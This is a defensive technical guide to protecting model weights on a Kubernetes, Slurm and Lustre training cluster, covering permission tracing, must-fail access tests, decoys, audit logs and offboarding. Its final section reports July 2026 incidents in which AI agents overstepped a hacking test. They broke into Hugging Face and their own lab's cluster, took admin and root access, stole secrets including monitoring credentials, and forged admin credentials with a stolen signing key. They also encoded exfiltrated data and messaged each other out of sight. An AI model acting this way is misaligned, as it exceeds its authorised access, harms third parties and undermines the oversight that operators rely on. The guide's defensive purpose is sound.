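It is polite to warn whoever watches the alerts before listing permissions. Intruders also list their permissions early on, and *RBAC Permission Enumeration Attempt* (Tsaousis, 2024) provides a rule that detects such requests in the audit log.

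### Tools that trace the paths

KubeHound, from Datadog, automatically builds a graph like this one for Kubernetes, including known ways to get from a container to its node. rbac-police searches for service accounts, pods and nodes with risky permissions. `kubectl-who-can` lists the identities that can perform a given action, and `rbac-lookup` lists the roles that a given identity has. BloodHound does similar work for Microsoft's directory services and can find the help-desk staff who can edit a group.

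Each of these covers one system, so none follows a path from a Kubernetes pod, through a numeric user ID, to a file on Lustre, or from a Slurm key to Ana's checkpoints. raesene also warns that most tools for auditing Kubernetes permissions probably support only RBAC. These tools are good for filling in the Kubernetes part of the graph, but somebody has to add the rest by hand.

### Tests that should fail

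To check whether the cluster really enforces the access limits described in the graph, the operators can create a test identity and have it attempt actions that should fail.

The tests need something to read that isn't the real model. The operators can put a decoy in `/lustre/m400/train`, a file of random numbers with a checkpoint's name and permissions. This script then acts as `test-eval`, an account that belongs to the evaluation group and nothing else:

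```bash
must_fail() {    # expected message, then the command
  local want=$1 out; shift
  if out=$("$@" 2>&1); then echo "OPEN: $*"
  elif ! grep -Eq "$want" <<<"$out"; then echo "UNCLEAR: $* -> $out"
  fi
}

must_fail "Permission denied" \
  sudo -u test-eval head -c 1 /lustre/m400/train/decoy/model.safetensors
must_fail "group not permitted|Invalid account" \
  sudo -u test-eval srun -p pretrain -A eval --gpus=1 --time=1 true
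must_fail "forbidden" \
  kubectl create job probe --image=busybox --dry-run=server \
  -n pretrain-restricted --as=test-eval --as-group=oidc:evaluation
```

The script checks the error message because a command can fail for the wrong reason. If Lustre is down, the first test fails regardless of permissions, so the script reports the result as unclear.

The `--dry-run=server` option sends a request through RBAC and the admission policies without creating anything. A dry run of a Job can't test a policy that checks pods, because it creates no pods. To test such a policy, the operators have to submit a real Job that breaks the rule and confirm that no pod appears.

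Some tests have to assume that an attacker already has access to a node. An operator can become root on a drained open node and try to mount `/m400`, or start a job on a restricted node and try to connect to an outside address. The mount and the connection should both fail. It's sensible to run the whole set of tests every week and after every upgrade, because at least one upgrade has changed who could use a Slurm partition.

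The decoy can also reveal intruders between tests, because nobody has a legitimate reason to open it. According to the security training organisation SANS, the early probes in the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face were each too minor to attract attention. SANS recommends planting false credentials and systems, since an AI agent can't easily tell them from real ones. Even one read of the decoy by any account other than the test account should page an operator.

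### What the records show about a read

Suppose someone opened a restricted checkpoint at 02:14 last Thursday. No single record on the cluster says who it was and what they did with it:

| Record | What it shows | What it misses | Who can erase or falsify it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kubernetes audit log | Who submitted a job and which volumes it asked for | Everything the job did with the files | Root on the control-plane machines |
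| Slurm accounting | Whose user ID ran on which nodes, and when | Files, and the real person if someone forged the request | Slurm Administrators, and root on the database machine |
| Lustre changelog | The file, the user ID and the node that opened it | How much the program read and where it sent it | Root on the storage servers. Root on a GPU node can falsify the user ID |
| Object storage log | The object and the credential | The person, if several share the credential | Storage administrators |
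| Logs kept on the node | Programs that ran and uses of `sudo` | Anything after an intruder turned logging off | Root on that node |
| Traffic counts at the gateway | How much data left, and where it went | What the data was | Root on the gateway |

The records are much more useful together. If the Lustre changelog shows that Ana's user ID opened the file from `gpu017`, an operator can look up who had jobs on that node:

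```bash
sacct -a -N gpu017 -S 2026-12-03T02:00 -E 2026-12-03T02:30 \
  -o jobid,user%20,account%20,start,end
```

If Ana had no job on `gpu017` at 02:14, somebody with root there was probably using her ID. A program can make this comparison for every open in `/lustre/m400`, and it would catch impersonation that looks like normal work in the storage log alone. It wouldn't catch a thief who used Slurm's key to submit a job as Ana, because that job would be in the accounting too, so someone would have to ask Ana whether she submitted it.

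The Kubernetes audit log needs setting up, because the API server doesn't write one unless the operators supply a policy. This one records the full content of changes in the restricted namespaces:

```yaml
apiVersion: audit.k8s.io/v1
kind: Policy
omitStages: ["RequestReceived"]
rules:
- level: Metadata
  resources:
  - group: ""
    resources: ["secrets"]
- level: Request
  namespaces: ["pretrain-restricted", "eval-restricted"]
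  verbs: ["create", "update", "patch", "delete"]
- level: Metadata
```

At the `Metadata` level, the log records that Ben created a Job but leaves out the Job's description, so it doesn't show which volumes the Job mounted. `Request` includes the description, but it would also copy the contents of Secrets into the log. Secrets therefore have their own rule at the top, since Kubernetes applies the first rule that matches.

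Every machine should send these records to the same protected server as its `sudo` recordings. An intruder can still stop a node from sending them, so an alarm should go off when a node that is running jobs sends no records. The operators should keep the records for at least a year. In its technical report on the July 2026 attack, OpenAI says its agents first wrote to a shared server without authorization on 20 April, three months before the alert that led to the investigation.

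### When someone leaves or changes project

Now suppose Ana moves from pretraining to the vision project. Someone removes her from `weights` in the identity provider, and it looks as if the job is done. Much of her access continues:

| What still works | How long it lasts | What ends it |
|---|---|---|
| Running jobs, open sessions and open files | Until they close | Cancelling the jobs and ending the sessions |
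| Group lists that nodes and storage servers have cached | Minutes to hours | Clearing the caches |
| Her Kubernetes login token | Until it expires | Rejecting her username in the API server's authentication settings |
| A Kubernetes client certificate | Until it expires | Kubernetes can't revoke one, so people shouldn't have them |
| Service-account tokens she copied | Until they expire, or for ever with the old type | Deleting the service account and creating it again |
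| SSH keys and permanent storage keys | Until someone deletes them | Searching every account for them |
| Checkpoints she owns | For ever | Changing the owner |
| CronJobs, `scrontab` entries and AI agents she set up | For ever | Stopping them or giving them a new owner |

A Linux process gets its groups when it starts and keeps them even if the user is later removed from one. Ana's training run and the terminal she left open on a login node therefore stay in `weights` until they end. Her jobs for the vision project do too, whichever Slurm account they use.

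The order of the steps matters. If an operator ends her sessions first, she can log in again and get the old groups from a cache. After removing her in the identity provider, the operators should therefore clear the caches, and only then end what is running:

```bash
sss_cache -u ana -g weights               # on every node
scontrol reconfigure
lctl set_param mdt.*.identity_flush=-1    # on the Lustre metadata servers
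scancel --user=ana
loginctl terminate-user ana               # on every login node
chown -R --from=ana m400-train /lustre/m400/train
sudo -u ana head -c 1 /lustre/m400/train/decoy/model.safetensors
```

The last command should fail. If Ana owns the run on 512 GPUs, `scancel` stops it and a colleague has to restart it from a checkpoint. The run continues if it belongs to `m400-train`.

When someone leaves the organisation, the operators also have to close that person's account. Locking the password isn't enough, because SSH keys may still work. `usermod --expiredate 1` expires a local Linux account, and the identity provider should do the equivalent for central accounts. The person's public keys may also be in the `authorized_keys` files of shared service accounts, perhaps from a debugging session. If the person ever had root on a machine, the operators have to replace the keys that person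 could have read there.

Sites tend to handle project changes badly. A departure usually has a checklist and a last day, but someone who moves teams keeps a working login and still answers her old colleagues' questions, and nobody wants to cut her off. If membership of `weights` expires every three months unless renewed, her access ends without anyone having to remember to remove it.

Withdrawing her access does not recover any copies she made of the weights. The operators can search the shared filesystem for large files she owns, ask her about laptops and outside storage, and check the storage logs for what she read in her last few weeks.

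### The July 2026 intrusions

In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face to look for the answers to a hacking test that OpenAI had set them. The break-in was fast, and removing the agents' access afterwards took a lot of work.

According to OpenAI's report, the agents went from running code in one worker pod to having administrator and host-level access on several Hugging Face clusters in under 13 hours. They ran code on 41 production workers, became root on at least one node, and downloaded four private code repositories. According to Hugging Face's summary, reproduced in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026), the only customer content they reached was five datasets connected with the test.

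Much of the damage in the Hugging Face intrusion came through one permission. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, which summarises Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), reports that a set-up error gave `system:masters` rights to a connector shared by several clusters. Anyone holding the connector's credential was an administrator on all of them. Reviewing which accounts belonged to the `system:masters` group could have revealed the mistake beforehand. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* similarly concludes that the agents relied mainly on exposed service credentials once they could run code, and that the usual remedies of narrow permissions and short-lived credentials still apply.

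Hugging Face's security tools raised signals, but noze says staff didn't connect them or treat them as urgent enough during the attack. Most of the attack happened over a weekend. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) lists what the company did next. It closed the flaws, rebuilt the compromised nodes, revoked the stolen credentials and began replacing others as a precaution. It also put stricter admission rules on its clusters and changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a person within minutes on any day. According to noze, the company also blocked pods from reaching the cloud provider's metadata service, which hands out credentials for the node.

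The precautionary replacement was wise. According to noze, a simple search of the logs found only a quarter of the secrets that the investigators recovered, because the agents had encoded what they sent. After a break-in, replacing every credential that the compromised machines could read is safer than replacing only those that appear in a log.

Hugging Face used AI models to reconstruct more than 17,000 recorded actions, but the commercial models it tried first refused to process real attack data. It switched to an open-weight model on its own machines, which also avoided sending the stolen credentials to an outside provider. A site that plans to investigate incidents this way should choose and test such a model in advance.

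The agents had also compromised OpenAI's research cluster. On 19 July they read 956 secrets there, including credentials for OpenAI's security monitoring tool, and became administrators of a Kubernetes cluster. The same day, agents from another internal model found a signing key that earlier agents had stolen and left in a readable cache. The key still worked, so they used it to create a new administrator credential. An intruder with a valid signing key can do this even after their accounts are deleted.

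OpenAI also had an earlier chance to act. On 27 June, an alert led its staff to agents exchanging messages through an internal server, and the people on call decided that the test could continue. On 19 July, the first alert came at 12:03 UTC. The agents read the secrets at about 14:43, according to the report's timeline, and responders began stopping the tests at 17:37.

The clean-up took much longer. In the first hours of 20 July, responders shut down six pods the agents had created, disabled 311 repositories the agents had used for messages, and deleted 22 administrator accounts. OpenAI reimaged the compromised nodes and began rebuilding the whole cluster. It moved all workloads in that research environment into micro virtual machines, much like those Kata Containers uses, and at first blocked all their outgoing traffic. OpenAI (2026) publicly acknowledged that the new controls slowed its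 research.

OpenAI then withdrew the model itself. By 23 July it reported that it had shut down every workload that used this family of models and locked the weights. On 29 July it found and shut down one more checkpoint from the same family, which had little traffic. OpenAI doesn't explain how it missed this one. A search of running jobs could easily miss a checkpoint that hardly anyone uses, but a register of copies would list it whether or not anyone was using it. OpenAI moved the checkpoints to restricted storage, deleted the copies it could find in their original locations, and began to rekey the checkpoints (encrypt them again under new keys). The old keys can't decrypt the rekeyed files, but rekeying doesn't affect a copy that someone has already decrypted.

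In response to these failures, OpenAI plans to limit outgoing traffic with firewalls that the workloads can't change, and to apply a second, independent set of network controls inside each sandbox. It is adding sensors on nodes, decoys that raise an alarm, and automated probes that regularly test whether its controls work. It is also building a way to stop every run of a given test at once.

The most useful measure for other sites is a time limit on responding to alerts. OpenAI expects monitors of the models' written reasoning to notify staff within 30 minutes of finding something worrying, and staff to pause the work if they can't establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. On 19 July, a pause within an hour of the first alert would have come before the agents read the secrets. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have paged its security team more than a day before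 the agents broke into Hugging Face, but this is the company's own estimate, made after the fact.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, independently reviewed how the models behaved. METR (2026) notes that OpenAI set the review period as 26 June to 13 July, which leaves out the events of 19 July and the clean-up. OpenAI also brought in outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, to validate its key findings.

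The operators of the example cluster can rehearse the hardest part of this response with an unannounced drill once a year. Someone picks an old version of the restricted model, hides one or two decoy copies, and then asks the team to stop every job that uses that version and lock every copy. The time the team takes to find the decoys is a fair estimate of how long a real lockdown would take.
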